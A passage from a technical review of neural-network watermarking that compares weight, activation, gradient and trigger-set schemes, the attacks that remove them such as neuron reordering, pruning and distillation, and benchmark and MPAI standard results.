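Now let the neurons change places, each keeping its own incoming and outgoing weights. The activations are 0.5 and 2, and the output is:

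4 × 0.5 + 1 × 2 = 4

The two networks give the same output for every input because addition does not depend on order, so their accuracy is identical and no test of their outputs can distinguish them.

Suppose the owner's key for one bit is the column (1, −2). In the original network the projection is 1 × 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the bit is 1. After the swap it is 1 × 0.5 − 2 × 2 = −3.5, so the bit reads as 0. The same activations are present, but each key entry now multiplies the wrong one. The number of possible orders for a layer of 512 neurons has 1,167 digits, so the owner cannot try them all.

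Lukas and colleagues compared eleven schemes, and only DeepSigns failed when they reordered neurons. But in *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment*, Li, Wang and Zhu (2021) tested four white-box schemes, including the one by Uchida and colleagues, and none passed verification after reordering.

The position of the marked layer could explain why the Uchida mark survived in one study and not in the other. Averaging the filters protects the mark when the filters in its own layer are reordered, but not when those in the previous layer are. Lukas and colleagues marked layers of 432 and 9,408 weights, the sizes of the first layers in their networks. A first layer's inputs are the image's red, green and blue values, which can't be reordered without altering the image. Li, Wang and Zhu marked the second and third layers, where the inputs come from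 other neurons.

Reordering neurons is one of several changes that preserve a network's function. *MeMark* and DeepSigns both require the owner to find particular neurons again, and many weight marks require finding particular weights. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (2023) reports that existing white-box marks are fragile when someone reorders or rescales neurons, and that they assume the suspect network has the same structure as the original. Structural changes that leave the outputs intact can therefore defeat them too.

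### Putting the neurons back

The owner can respond by restoring the original order before reading the mark. Li, Wang and Zhu do this with 160 artificial images, designed so that each neuron in the marked layer responds to each image with a value near either 0 or 2.5. Each neuron's sequence of low and high responses is distinct enough to identify it even if about 40% of the responses have flipped. More than 97% of neurons went back to the right place with the artificial images, compared with only about 1% with ordinary training images.

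After realignment of a reordered ResNet-18, 95–99% of verifications succeeded, depending on the scheme. The range fell to 75–90% when the researchers had also fine-tuned the reordered network, and to 74–84% when they had pruned it instead.

In *Find the Lady*, De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2023) compare weights instead of responses. For each neuron in the owner's original copy, they find the neuron in the suspect network whose incoming weights point in the most similar direction. They had first tried sorting neurons by the size of their weights, but the sizes were so close together that quantisation changed the order before it affected accuracy.

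They tested the comparison on one reordered layer in each of nine networks for tasks such as classifying images and detecting objects. The method returned every neuron to its place after further training for up to 10% of the original training time. At 8-bit precision, it restored every neuron in eight networks and 98% in the ninth. When they pruned 91% of the layer's weights, it restored at least 98% in eight networks but only 66% in YOLO, an object detector. The method also made a Uchida watermark readable again. The owner must keep the original model, which is a small burden, but the method also assumes that each original neuron still has a counterpart in the altered model.

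More recent activation marks still need to be realigned if the network's neurons are reordered. *MeMark* assigns each bit to one neuron at one time step and trains the neuron's internal charge to lie above or below its firing threshold when the secret input arrives. The key lists those positions, so if the neurons are reordered, it points to the wrong ones until the owner locates the right ones. But the mark survives ordinary changes. In a spiking language model with 215 million weights, all 20 of the 64-bit keys tested still passed after fine-tuning, 90% pruning, 8-bit quantisation and replacement of the output layers. Passing required at least 51 matching bits, which random guessing would achieve about once in a million tries.

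### GradSigns: a mark in the network's sensitivity to its input

Another way to avoid the problem is to put the mark in something that does not depend on the network's internal arrangement. *Don't Forget to Sign the Gradients!* (Aramoon, Chen and Qu, 2021) introduced GradSigns, which uses gradients with respect to the input. Such a gradient measures how much the network's classification penalty changes when one pixel gets slightly brighter, relative to the change in brightness. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the penalty by 0.002, the gradient at that pixel is about 0.2.

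The owner secretly chooses a class, a set of pixels and a matrix of random numbers between −1 and 1. An embedding term trains the network so that multiplying the matrix by the average gradients at those pixels, taken over images of the chosen class, gives the message. This term uses the same cross-entropy penalty as DeepSigns, with gradients in place of the centres.

Two networks that give identical outputs for every input also have identical input gradients, so neither reordering hidden neurons nor any other change that preserves the function exactly can affect this mark. Aramoon and colleagues did not test reordering. They wanted to let an owner read a multi-bit mark through an online service by submitting an image, changing one pixel slightly and comparing the scores.

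This takes many queries. A 64-bit mark on CIFAR-10 used 384 pixels and 50 images, so the owner needed 385 queries per image, or 19,250 in all. The service must also return probabilities, not just a label. The owner could still read the mark when the probabilities were rounded to one decimal place, if they changed the pixels by a larger amount.

Aramoon and colleagues tested marks of 16, 32 and 64 bits in networks for CIFAR-10, house numbers and faces. Marking lowered accuracy by between 0 and 1.1 points. The CIFAR-10 figures are approximate because the unmarked accuracy came from another team's paper. All the marks remained detectable after pruning followed by 10 passes of fine-tuning, as long as the network was still reasonably accurate. Rounding the weights to 8 bits caused at most 2 errors in 64 bits, but lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.7 points. The detection threshold is 44 matching bits,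 which can occur by chance up to three times in a thousand.

The mark also depends on the chosen class. If a user replaces the last layer to sort images into new categories, that class may no longer exist, and the owner then cannot compute the penalty whose gradients carry the message. With DeepSigns, the owner can still run the key images and read the hidden layer.

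## Watermarks made of trained responses to secret inputs

To check for a trigger-set watermark, the owner sends the secret inputs to a suspect model and counts how many get the chosen answers. The model only needs to return one label per query, whereas reading a GradSigns mark requires thousands of queries and a service that returns probabilities.

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, used 100 abstract images as secret inputs, each with a randomly chosen label such as "automobile". Molloy, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*, tried three kinds of secret input: ordinary images with text or a logo added, ordinary images with noise added, and images unrelated to the task. A network has to memorise the answer to each unrelated abstract image separately, but it can learn an added logo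 as a general pattern. The owner can then add the logo to new images to check for the watermark.

### Training and proof

Adi and colleagues trained the triggers with the same classification penalty as any other image, so they did not need an embedding term. They trained ResNet-18 networks in batches of 100 images and added two triggers to each batch. One pass through CIFAR-10 takes 500 batches, so each trigger appears about ten times per pass and each ordinary image once. The developer can add the mark from the start of training or by training a finished network further.

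A forger could run any 100 images through someone else's network, write down the answers and present both as a trigger set. To prevent this, Adi and colleagues have the owner publish a cryptographic commitment to the images and labels before anyone else sees the model. The commitment hides the images and labels and prevents the owner from changing them later.

Once the owner reveals the triggers to prove ownership, anyone who sees them can retrain the network to remove the watermark. The owner can prepare several trigger sets and reveal one per dispute, or could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the model gives the answers the owner committed to without revealing the images. Adi and colleagues outlined such a proof but left an efficient version to future work.

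### The chance of a false match

An unmarked classifier puts every image into some class, even an abstract picture. If the owner draws each label at random from ten classes, any answer has a one-in-ten chance of matching. The number of matches among 100 triggers then follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. The chance of at least k matches is:

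P(k or more) = Σ C(100, i) · 0.1^i · 0.9^(100−i), summed from i = k to 100

Here C(100, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 100.

| Matches out of 100 | Chance for an unmarked ten-class model |
|---|---|
| 16 or more | 1 in 25 |
| 20 or more | 1 in 500 |
| 30 or more | 1 in 41 million |
| 40 or more | 1 in 340 trillion |

The unmarked networks that Adi and colleagues tested fit this calculation. They matched 7 of 100 labels on CIFAR-10, 1 on CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes) and none on ImageNet. The expected numbers are 10, 1 and 0.1. The formula also agrees with the threshold of 0.15 that Lukas and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. If an owner tested 2.9 million unrelated ten-class models with a threshold of 30 matches out of 100, the expected number of false matches would be 0.07, so a mark can lose two thirds of its responses and still be strong evidence.

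The calculation holds even if an unmarked network puts most abstract pictures in the same class, because the owner assigns the labels at random. It fails if the owner gives every trigger the same label. A network that tends to classify strange pictures as frogs would match nearly all the triggers if that label were "frog". In that case, as in several of the later schemes, the owner has to measure the false-match rate on unmarked networks.

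### The first accuracy and fine-tuning results

In tests by Adi and colleagues, every marked network gave the chosen answer to all 100 triggers. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Dataset | No mark | Marked from the start | Marked after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.42% | 93.81% | 93.65% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.01% | 73.67% | 73.62% |
| ImageNet | 66.64% | 66.51% | not tested |

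The largest accuracy loss, 0.39 points on CIFAR-100, could be due to chance in a test of 10,000 images. Molloy and colleagues likewise reported that they could verify every marked model without losing accuracy, and that their marks resisted fine-tuning and pruning.

How well a mark survives fine-tuning depends on which layers the user trains. If only the last layer changes, the inner layers process each trigger as before. Adi and colleagues therefore tested last-layer and all-layer fine-tuning separately, each with the existing last layer and with a new, randomly initialised one. They used as many images and passes as in the original training.

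Marks embedded from the start of training kept roughly the same trigger accuracy (the share of triggers that get the chosen answer) in all four tests. Marks added to a finished network were less durable. On CIFAR-100, their trigger accuracy fell sharply when the researchers replaced the last layer and trained all the layers.

A mark can survive the loss of the last layer, which produces the labels, probably because the inner layers have learned to represent each trigger much like an ordinary image of its assigned class. A new last layer that learns to recognise ordinary cars will then also label a trigger from the "automobile" class correctly.

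Fine-tuning on a new task damaged the watermark more. After 20 passes on STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes, a network first trained on CIFAR-10 still matched 72 of its 100 triggers, and one first trained on CIFAR-100 matched 62. A network moved from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 matched only 24, which is still overwhelming evidence because only 0.1 matches would be expected by chance. Adi and colleagues got these figures by putting the original last layer back on the fine-tuned network. An owner who can only send queries cannot do this, so the results do not show that black-box verification survives a change of task.

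Overwriting was less of a threat to this kind of mark than to the weight watermark of Uchida and colleagues. Adi and colleagues trained a marked network on 100 new triggers, as a rival claimant might, and found that the original responses outlasted the new ones when the network was then fine-tuned. The two marks can coexist because they concern different inputs, whereas two weight marks have to be written into the same averaged weights. The rival also has to add a mark after the network has been trained, which makes that mark less durable.

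### Why the responses fade

The user's fine-tuning images do not include the triggers, so nothing penalises a change that spoils the model's responses to them. During the original training, the triggers in the next few batches would have corrected such a change.

A small change δ in the weights changes the error on the triggers by approximately:

g·δ + ½·δᵀHδ

Here g is the slope of the trigger error and H is its curvature. Marking ends when the trigger error is close to a minimum, so g is nearly zero and the curvature term dominates. This term is positive in almost every direction that affects the triggers, and it grows with the square of the distance the weights move, so moving them twice as far increases the trigger error by about four times as much. If a user trains only the last layer, δ is zero in every other layer.

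This is a case of catastrophic forgetting, a network's tendency to lose an old skill while learning a new one. Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, measured it for five trigger-set schemes, including the one by Adi and colleagues. They marked networks with 200 triggers while training them on 70% of the remaining CIFAR-10 images, then fine-tuned all the layers for 50 passes on the other 30%. All five schemes lost trigger accuracy, and none was consistently the most durable. One of the five has a mathematical guarantee, but only for weight changes up to a certain size.

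The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, may explain why these results are worse than the original ones. Adi and colleagues fine-tuned at the low rate they had used at the end of training. Ngo and colleagues used rates 10 to 100 times their own final training rate, the highest of which was the rate they had used at the start of training. Both choices are realistic, since a user who wants a small adjustment will choose a low rate and one with a lot of new data may choose a higher one.

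An unmarked ResNet-18 reached 87.86% accuracy in these tests. The method of Adi and colleagues lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points, while entangled watermark embedding (EWE), a more elaborate scheme that makes the network process triggers and ordinary images in similar ways, lowered it by 5.5 to 5.8 points.

Triggers that all had the same label usually lasted longer than triggers with different labels. Ngo and colleagues suggest that a single label takes up less of the network's capacity and gives it more examples to learn from. With a single label, however, the owner can no longer use the simple calculation of the false-match rate.

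Ngo and colleagues found that faded responses can sometimes be restored by training the fine-tuned network on the original images again, without any triggers. In some cases trigger accuracy returned to 100%. This worked best with triggers unrelated to the task and after fine-tuning at a low learning rate. It mostly failed when the triggers were ordinary images with text stamped on them, and sometimes lowered trigger accuracy further. They suggest that gentle fine-tuning leaves the weights in the same valley of the training objective, so training on the original data can bring them back to the bottom, where the triggers also worked.

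To use this as evidence, the owner needs permission to train the suspect model, either through a service that offers fine-tuning or through a neutral examiner. Random labels are useful here too, because an unmarked network cannot learn them from the retraining.

### Rehearsing the copy: T2S

Distillation is harder for a watermark to survive, because the new model inherits none of the old weights and usually never sees a trigger. When Ngo and colleagues trained a new ResNet-18 on a marked model's labels for ordinary images, the method of Adi and colleagues kept 18% trigger accuracy with unrelated images as triggers and 0% with noisy images. EWE kept 69% and 65.5% respectively. Training these copies on the original data did not restore the lost responses.

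Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T2S*, rehearse the copying while they embed the mark. They begin with a marked network and an unmarked stand-in for the copier's model, and then alternate two steps. The stand-in takes a training step towards the marked network's outputs on ordinary images. The developer then measures the stand-in's error on the triggers, traces how the marked network's weights contributed to it, and adjusts those weights:

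θ_T ← θ_T − μ(∂L_WM/∂θ_T + α·∂L_task/∂θ_T)

θ_T is the marked network's weights, μ is the learning rate, L_WM is the stand-in's error on the triggers, and L_task is the marked network's error on ordinary images. α, set to 50 for CIFAR-10, controls how much the ordinary task counts. The marked network therefore learns to answer ordinary images in a way that also trains a copy to give the secret responses.

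The triggers are 500 images with an added pattern. On CIFAR-10, the pattern captures features of trucks, and the network learns to label all the images "frog". Unmarked networks labelled only 0.32% of them "frog", so using a single label causes few false matches here. Watermarking reduced accuracy by 0.51 points on CIFAR-10, 0.26 on CIFAR-100 and 0.14 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The table shows the trigger accuracy of three kinds of copy.

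| How the copy learned | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| From the marked network's probabilities | 99.9% | 95.4% |
| From its labels only | 97.6% | 68.7% |
| From its probabilities and the true labels | 73.9% | 80.7% |

When the triggers were made by adding text to images, a copy that learned only from labels kept none of the responses on either dataset. The last row shows ordinary distillation into a smaller model. The new model also learns from the true labels, which do not carry the mark, and this weakens the secret responses. Results on CIFAR-10 also varied widely between trials, with a standard deviation of 19 points.

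Compressing the marked network itself had little effect on the mark. When Mei and colleagues quantised the weights to 4 bits, trigger accuracy stayed at 100%, although ordinary accuracy fell by more than 5 points. Pruning up to half the weights affected neither figure much. Pruning more than half sharply reduced ordinary accuracy, and the mark began to fail when they removed more than about 70%, so a user would ruin the classifier before erasing its mark by pruning.

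### Compressed images as triggers: ComMark

A visible stamp or an abstract picture can alert whoever runs the suspect model, who may then refuse to answer the query. *ComMark* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses triggers that look like ordinary images. It creates them by applying the main steps of JPEG compression, which splits an image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, converts each block into a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the fine detail that people hardly notice. The network learns to assign any image with these compression traces to one secret class.

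The watermark lowered accuracy by 1.67 points on CIFAR-10, 1.53 on traffic signs, 1.03 on CIFAR-100 and 0.58 on faces. On CIFAR-10, trigger accuracy remained above 95% after the researchers pruned 90% of the weights, and the mark failed only when they reduced precision to 2 bits. Trigger accuracy was 98.10% after 100 passes of fine-tuning, but the researchers fine-tuned only the last layer, so the weights that recognise compression could not change. This figure is therefore not comparable with the all-layer results of Ngo and colleagues.

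Some of the copying results are also weaker than they look. Copies of the traffic-sign network reached 100% trigger accuracy in two tests, but classified only 4.69% and 3.74% of ordinary signs correctly. A model that always output the secret class would also score 100% on the triggers. The CIFAR-10 results are more convincing. One copy classified 72% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 88% for the marked network, and output the secret class for 99% of the triggers.

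Using JPEG compression as the trigger may cause errors in ordinary use, because JPEG is one of the most common image formats. The marked networks gave the secret answer to over 99% of images compressed in this way, so a customer who submits an ordinary JPEG saved at a similar quality could get the wrong label. Accuracy tests would miss these errors unless the test set contained such files.

### Marking an encoder before anyone knows the classes: ArmSSL

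Using a trigger set normally requires the owner to know which labels the suspect model can give. The owner of an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers describing its features, does not know these labels. Developers train encoders on unlabelled images, and other people add classifiers for their own tasks. *ArmSSL* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the chosen label with a difference between two outputs.

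The owner takes images from one cluster of similar pictures and makes a second version of each with a secret pattern added. Further training makes the encoder's descriptions of the two versions as unrelated as possible. If r is the description of the clean version and r′ that of the altered one, this part of the objective reduces:

|r·r′| / (‖r‖·‖r′‖)

This is the absolute value of the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two descriptions point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A classifier built on the encoder should then give the two versions clearly different probabilities, whatever its classes are. The owner submits many pairs and tests statistically whether the differences are larger than an unmarked model would produce. The service has to return probabilities, as with GradSigns.

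Other parts of the objective keep the encoder's descriptions of ordinary images close to the originals and spread the descriptions of altered images among them. Without this spreading, the altered images can form a tight cluster that reveals the watermark. In two earlier schemes, the descriptions of altered images had an average similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.85 for clean images of the same class.

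Watermarking lowered the accuracy of encoders trained on CIFAR-10 by an average of 0.25 to 0.60 points across four later tasks, depending on the training method. For ImageNet encoders, the average loss was 1.13 points. Individual tasks lost up to 3.2 points, so a particular customer could see a noticeable loss even when the average is small. The test gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁶ for every marked model in these comparisons and at least 0.89 for the unmarked ones. Jiang and colleagues set their threshold at 0.05, but a gap this large would allow a far stricter one.

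### Secret prompts for language models

In a language model, the trigger can be a secret prompt, and the chosen answer can be an unusual reply. A long enough reply makes false matches very unlikely, even with few prompts. If the owner picks five word fragments at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, a uniform guess would match all five about once in 3 × 10²³ tries. A natural sentence would be much weaker evidence, because language models do not guess uniformly and so an unmarked model might well produce it.

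Language models that classify text have only a few possible answers, so the owner needs more triggers. Yang and colleagues watermarked GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, after adapting it to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Their triggers were reviews stripped of articles, auxiliary verbs, adjectives and words such as "and", which is roughly equivalent to compressing an image. Watermarking lowered accuracy from 89.3% to 88.0%.

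| Model | Triggers given the chosen answer |
|---|---|
| Unmarked | 48.8% |
| Marked | 99.4% |
| Marked, then fine-tuned | 86.8% |
| Copy trained on the marked model's answers | 72.7% |

The unmarked model gave the chosen answer about half the time because there were only two possible answers. Assuming independent answers, an owner who sent 100 such reviews to an unmarked model would expect about 49 matches, with a standard deviation of 5. The fine-tuned model's 87 matches would be conclusive, and even the copy's 73 would be almost five standard deviations above chance. But people who write in a clipped style might trigger the watermark by accident, much like customers who submit JPEG files to a network marked with ComMark.

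Averaging a marked model's weights with those of an unmarked model halves the strength of a watermark stored in the weights. The effect on trained responses is harder to predict because a reply depends on many layers whose effects do not simply add up. The merged model may give the whole secret reply or none of it. An owner who relies on a single prompt could lose the mark entirely, but with several prompts the owner can count how many still work.

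## Eleven watermarks put through the same tests

The results so far are hard to compare because each team chose its own networks, fine-tuning method and rule for when a mark is gone. Lukas and colleagues ran the same set of tests on eleven watermarks for image classifiers. They published the work in 2021 and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022.

Eight of the eleven have already come up: the Uchida weight mark, DeepSigns, the abstract images of Adi and colleagues, the three kinds of trigger from Molloy and colleagues (Content, Noise and Unrelated), EWE and Frontier Stitching. The other three are DeepMarks, Blackmarks and DAWN. DeepMarks is a weight watermark much like Uchida's. Blackmarks uses slightly altered images as triggers and encodes each bit by which group of classes the network's prediction falls in. DAWN leaves the owner's network unmarked and gives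 wrong answers to 1% or 2% of queries, so that a copy trained on the answers learns the mistakes.

The marked networks were a wide ResNet for CIFAR-10, which classified 94.20% of test images correctly, and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, which classified 75.48% correctly. Lukas and colleagues tried 29 ways of removing the marks. Seven alter each image before it reaches the network, fifteen alter the network's weights, and seven train a new network on the marked network's outputs. As before, a mark counted as removed only if the resulting network lost at most five percentage points of accuracy.

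Poor settings can make any watermark look weak, so the researchers tried several settings for most schemes and removal methods. They treated each pairing as a game. The attacker's score is the altered network's accuracy if the mark is gone, and zero if it is still there. The owner picks the setting that minimises the attacker's best score. This scoring is flawed because it doesn't count damage the mark does to the owner's own network. That damage also lowers the accuracy of any network derived from it, so a harmful setting can look like a good defence.

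### One rule for every threshold

Most of the original papers did not explain how many matches an owner needs to claim a network. Lukas and colleagues therefore applied the 5% rule described earlier to every scheme, using 30 unmarked networks for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet. The table gives the share of the mark that must match.

| Scheme | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.072 | 0.002 |
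| Noise | 0.487 | 0.023 |
| Unrelated | 0.149 | 0.007 |
| Adi | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| EWE | 0.052 | 0.164 |
| Frontier Stitching | 0.533 | 0.716 |
| Blackmarks | 0.623 | 0.807 |
| DAWN | 0.164 | 0.006 |
| Uchida | 0.580 | 0.582 |
| DeepMarks | 0.396 | 0.318 |
| DeepSigns | 0.525 | 0.585 |

The raw figures would be misleading without these thresholds. If an altered ImageNet network still matches 70% of each mark, that is overwhelming evidence for the abstract images of Adi and colleagues but no evidence for Blackmarks, because unmarked networks often match that much.

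To put all the schemes on one scale, Lukas and colleagues converted each matching share x, using the scheme's threshold θ:

rescaled share = 0.5 + 0.5 · (x − θ) / (1 − θ)

A perfect match scores 1, and a match exactly at the threshold scores 0.5. On ImageNet, a raw share of 0.70 becomes 0.85 for Adi, 0.64 for Uchida, 0.47 for Frontier Stitching and 0.22 for Blackmarks. Of these four marks, only Adi and Uchida have survived, because their scores are above 0.5.

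The 5% rule is so lenient that any watermark failing it is effectively gone, but one that passes may still be too weak to support an accusation.

### Accuracy cost and the missing class

Most of the marks lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on both datasets. DeepMarks lowered it the least, while DeepSigns caused a much larger drop on ImageNet, as described earlier. Several of the schemes' inventors had reported smaller losses. Adi and colleagues, for example, lost 0.13 points on ImageNet when they marked a network from the start of training. Lukas and colleagues added the marks to finished networks, which may account for part of the difference.

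Overall accuracy can also hide damage concentrated in one class. Lukas and colleagues noticed that with some schemes, including Content and EWE, a network could unlearn an entire class while it learned the mark. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, this lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.1 points. On CIFAR-10, which has ten, it would lower accuracy by more than nine points and be obvious.

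The design of these two schemes suggests how this happens. Both take images from one class, add a small square and train the network to put them in another class. On ImageNet, the researchers used tiger sharks as the first class, with stingrays as the second for Content and hammerheads for EWE. With Content, for example, the network is supposed to learn to classify tiger sharks as stingrays only when the square is present, but it may learn to do so for every tiger shark, which gives the trigger images the intended label equally well.

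A one-point drop in accuracy could therefore mean that the model got slightly worse on every class or that it stopped recognising about thirteen classes. Lukas and colleagues recommend reporting the loss for individual classes as well as the average. Few of the accuracy figures in the earlier sections include this breakdown.

### Ordinary changes and changes aimed at a mark

No scheme withstood all 29 methods. Whether this matters to an owner depends on which methods defeated the scheme, because some are routine and others would be used only to remove a watermark.

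The routine changes to the weights included four kinds of fine-tuning, pruning of 10% to 95% of the weights, and quantisation to 4 or 5 bits followed by a little more training. The Uchida mark survived all of them on both datasets. It also survived overwriting with a second mark. This is consistent with the BER of 0.31 that Nagai and colleagues measured, because 69% correct bits is above the threshold. For the other schemes, the paper does not separate the effects of ordinary fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation, so it gives less evidence about their durability than you would expect from a study of this size.

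Only one change to the weights removed the Uchida mark, and Lukas and colleagues had designed it for that purpose. It exploits the way the owner reads the mark and also removed DeepMarks and DeepSigns. Reordering the neurons removed only DeepSigns. Comparing the service's answers for several versions of the same image defeated DAWN.

Two older methods designed to remove trigger sets worked less well than intended. The first is meant to reconstruct the secret pattern and train the network to ignore it, but it usually weakened the marks without removing them. The second pushes the weights far from their trained values and then restores the network's accuracy. It removed five of the eleven marks on CIFAR-10 but only two on ImageNet.

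Marks were generally harder to remove on ImageNet. Lukas and colleagues suggest this is because the task is more complex and any interference reduces accuracy more. Only EWE on ImageNet survived every change to the weights. Most watermark papers test only small images, so their results may understate durability in larger classifiers. However, survival on one dataset did not reliably predict survival on the other.

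### Copies trained on the answers

The most damaging methods trained another network on the marked network's outputs, as in distillation, and left the marked network unchanged. Almost none of the watermarks survived in the copy. If the copy has a different architecture, the owner's key for a watermark in the weights cannot be applied to it.

The most effective version was transfer learning, in which the copier takes an unrelated network already trained on other photographs and trains it further on the marked network's answers. On ImageNet this removed nine of the eleven marks, leaving only Noise and Blackmarks. On CIFAR-10 the researchers say it removed every mark, although their detailed results list DAWN as surviving.

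EWE survived when the copy started from random weights but not when it started from an already trained network. Lukas and colleagues think the EWE mark sits in the simple features that a network's early layers detect. A copy that starts from random weights has to learn such features from the marked network's answers and may learn the mark with them, while a copy that starts from a trained network already has such features.

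No single method removed all eleven marks on ImageNet, but transfer learning combined with a second standard training technique did. Someone using this combination would not need to know which of the eleven schemes the owner had chosen. The best removals lowered accuracy by less than one point on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet they lowered it by three points for EWE and at most two for the others, so the five-point limit did not decide the outcome.

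### The price of a removal

Lukas and colleagues ran everything on one type of graphics processor, which then rented for 43 cents an hour. Training the ImageNet network from scratch took about 100 hours and cost $43. Transfer learning took 23 hours and cost about $10.

They conclude that the price of computing is unlikely to deter anyone from copying. Copying saves little on computing, though, because someone with the labelled images could train an equivalent network for $33 more. The more valuable saving is in the labels, which the marked network supplies for free.

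The copier still needs suitable images. On CIFAR-10, a successful copy took about 5,000 unlabelled images with transfer learning and 20,000 without it. On ImageNet it took at least 500,000 either way, more than a third of the training set. When the researchers used photographs from a different collection and started from random weights, all seven trigger-set marks they tested survived on CIFAR-10. Under the same conditions, they could not produce an accurate copy on ImageNet.

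### How far the result reaches

The tests favoured the attacker. An attacker altering the weights had a third of the original training images, and one training a copy had all of them, but without the labels. Both also knew the network's layout. A thief who had a leaked hospital classifier but no scans would be in a much worse position.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2021) gave the attacker less data, only half of the test images and none of the training data. It also tested eleven schemes, at least six of which were in the other study, against six known attacks. Every scheme failed at least two attacks, but the two that defeated all eleven do not erase the watermark. In one, the operator of the suspect service recognises the trigger images and avoids giving the secret answers. In the other, a rival adds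 a second watermark, and the first may well remain. The overall result is therefore stronger evidence about ownership disputes than about durability. However, Lee and colleagues then defeated all eleven schemes with attacks adapted to each scheme's design.

They also found that the original papers tested ten of the eleven schemes against at most three of the six attacks, although all six were known at the time. This probably explains much of the gap between the original results and the later ones.

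Both studies cover only image classifiers and schemes from 2021 or earlier, so they provide no direct evidence on LoRA, merging or language models. Papers on newer schemes have adopted some of the tests. *DeepTracer* (2025) cites Lukas and colleagues when listing quantisation and transfer learning as threats. It applies fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation to a network that has already been copied, which is harder for a watermark to survive than copying or modification alone. It reports that its watermark lasts as long as the copy remains usable. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, most rivals of ComMark failed at 3 or 4 bits, and their trigger accuracy fell below 50% after 90% pruning. In both cases, though, the scheme's designers again chose the tests.

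### A testing standard from MPAI

A standard could take that choice away from the designers. MPAI (Moving Picture, Audio and Data Coding by Artificial Intelligence) is a non-profit in Geneva that writes technical standards for AI-based data coding. It formed a watermarking committee in 2022 and issued its first testing specification in January 2023 (MPAI, 2026). A second specification, issued in November 2024, added fingerprints. IEEE, the engineering association, published its adopted version as standard 3309 in June 2026 (IEEE, 2026).

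MPAI's *Neural Network Traceability* (2025), the current edition, sets out the procedure. The tester takes M unmarked networks and D messages, and writes each message into a copy of each network, producing M × D marked networks. The tester then applies the same change to every network, marked and unmarked, tries to read the mark in each, and counts misses, false alarms and wrong symbols. The prescribed changes include added noise, pruning of up to 90% of the weights, quantisation down to 2 bits, fine-tuning for up to half the original number of training passes, distillation, and overwriting.

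MPAI's false-alarm rate understates how often a detector flags unmarked networks. MPAI divides the number of false alarms by all M × (D + 1) networks, although only the M unmarked ones can produce a false alarm. With 10 unmarked networks and 9 messages, a detector that flagged everything would have a reported false-alarm rate of 10%, while its FPR in the normal sense, the rate among unmarked networks, would be 100%.

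In May 2026 MPAI issued a further specification, *Neural Network Watermarking – Technologies*, which applies the procedure to three methods. The first two are the Uchida weight mark and a trigger set like that of Adi and colleagues. The third, No-Constraint Traceability (NCT), changes weights at secret positions and later checks how closely the weights there correlate with the recorded values. MPAI tested all three on CIFAR-10 with two networks, VGG16 and the much smaller ResNet8.

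### What MPAI's percentages measure

The tables of quality results are headed "Top-1 accuracy", but the document elsewhere defines the measure as the relative change in classification error. If a network's error rises from 10% to 10.5%, the table shows 5, although accuracy falls by 0.5 points.

Converting the figures requires the unmarked networks' error rates, which the tables omit but which can be estimated from the damaged networks. A ten-class network that guesses at random has an error of about 90%. Quantising the VGG16 with the Uchida mark to 2 bits raised its error by 765%, so if it was then guessing, its error started at about 10% (90/8.65). The same calculation for ResNet8 gives about 20%.

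| Mark | Network | Reported change in error | Approximate accuracy points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida | VGG16 | 2% | 0.2 |
| Uchida | ResNet8 | 5% | 1 |
| Trigger set | VGG16 | 7% | 0.7 |
| Trigger set | ResNet8 | 7% | 1.4 |
| NCT, 16,144 weights, late in training | VGG16 | 1% | 0.1 |
| NCT, 16,144 weights, late in training | ResNet8 | 175% | 35 |

MPAI reports absolute values, so the smaller changes could be gains or losses. The 175% change must be a loss, since error cannot fall by more than 100%. A summary table gives 192% for the same test, without explaining the difference. Either way, NCT ruined the small network when it changed that many weights late in training, while changing 64 weights at the start had no measurable effect.

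Chance probably explains much of the small differences. A weaker Uchida mark changed VGG16's error by 5% and a stronger one by 2%, but if the mark were the cause, the stronger one should have had the larger effect. The tables don't include ranges from repeated training runs, which would settle this.

The ResNet8 results show how durability differs between watermarking the weights and training the network to give specific responses. The error columns give the relative increase in the marked network's error caused by each change.

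| Change | Uchida: BER | Rise in error | Trigger set: responses kept | Rise in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 more passes of training | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 4-bit weights | 0 | 13% | 54% | 39% |
| 2-bit weights | 0 | 345% | 12% | 249% |
| 50% pruned | 0 | 73% | 30% | 161% |
| 90% pruned | 0 | 372% | 10% | 273% |

MPAI's threshold for the trigger set is 40%. The text says the mark was always retrieved, which is wrong for three of these rows. The VGG16 pruning results list trigger accuracies of 600% and 682%, almost certainly because someone swapped two columns. The text also says every Uchida mark was read without error, although the weakest ones had bit error rates of 0.14 and 0.25 before anyone altered the networks.

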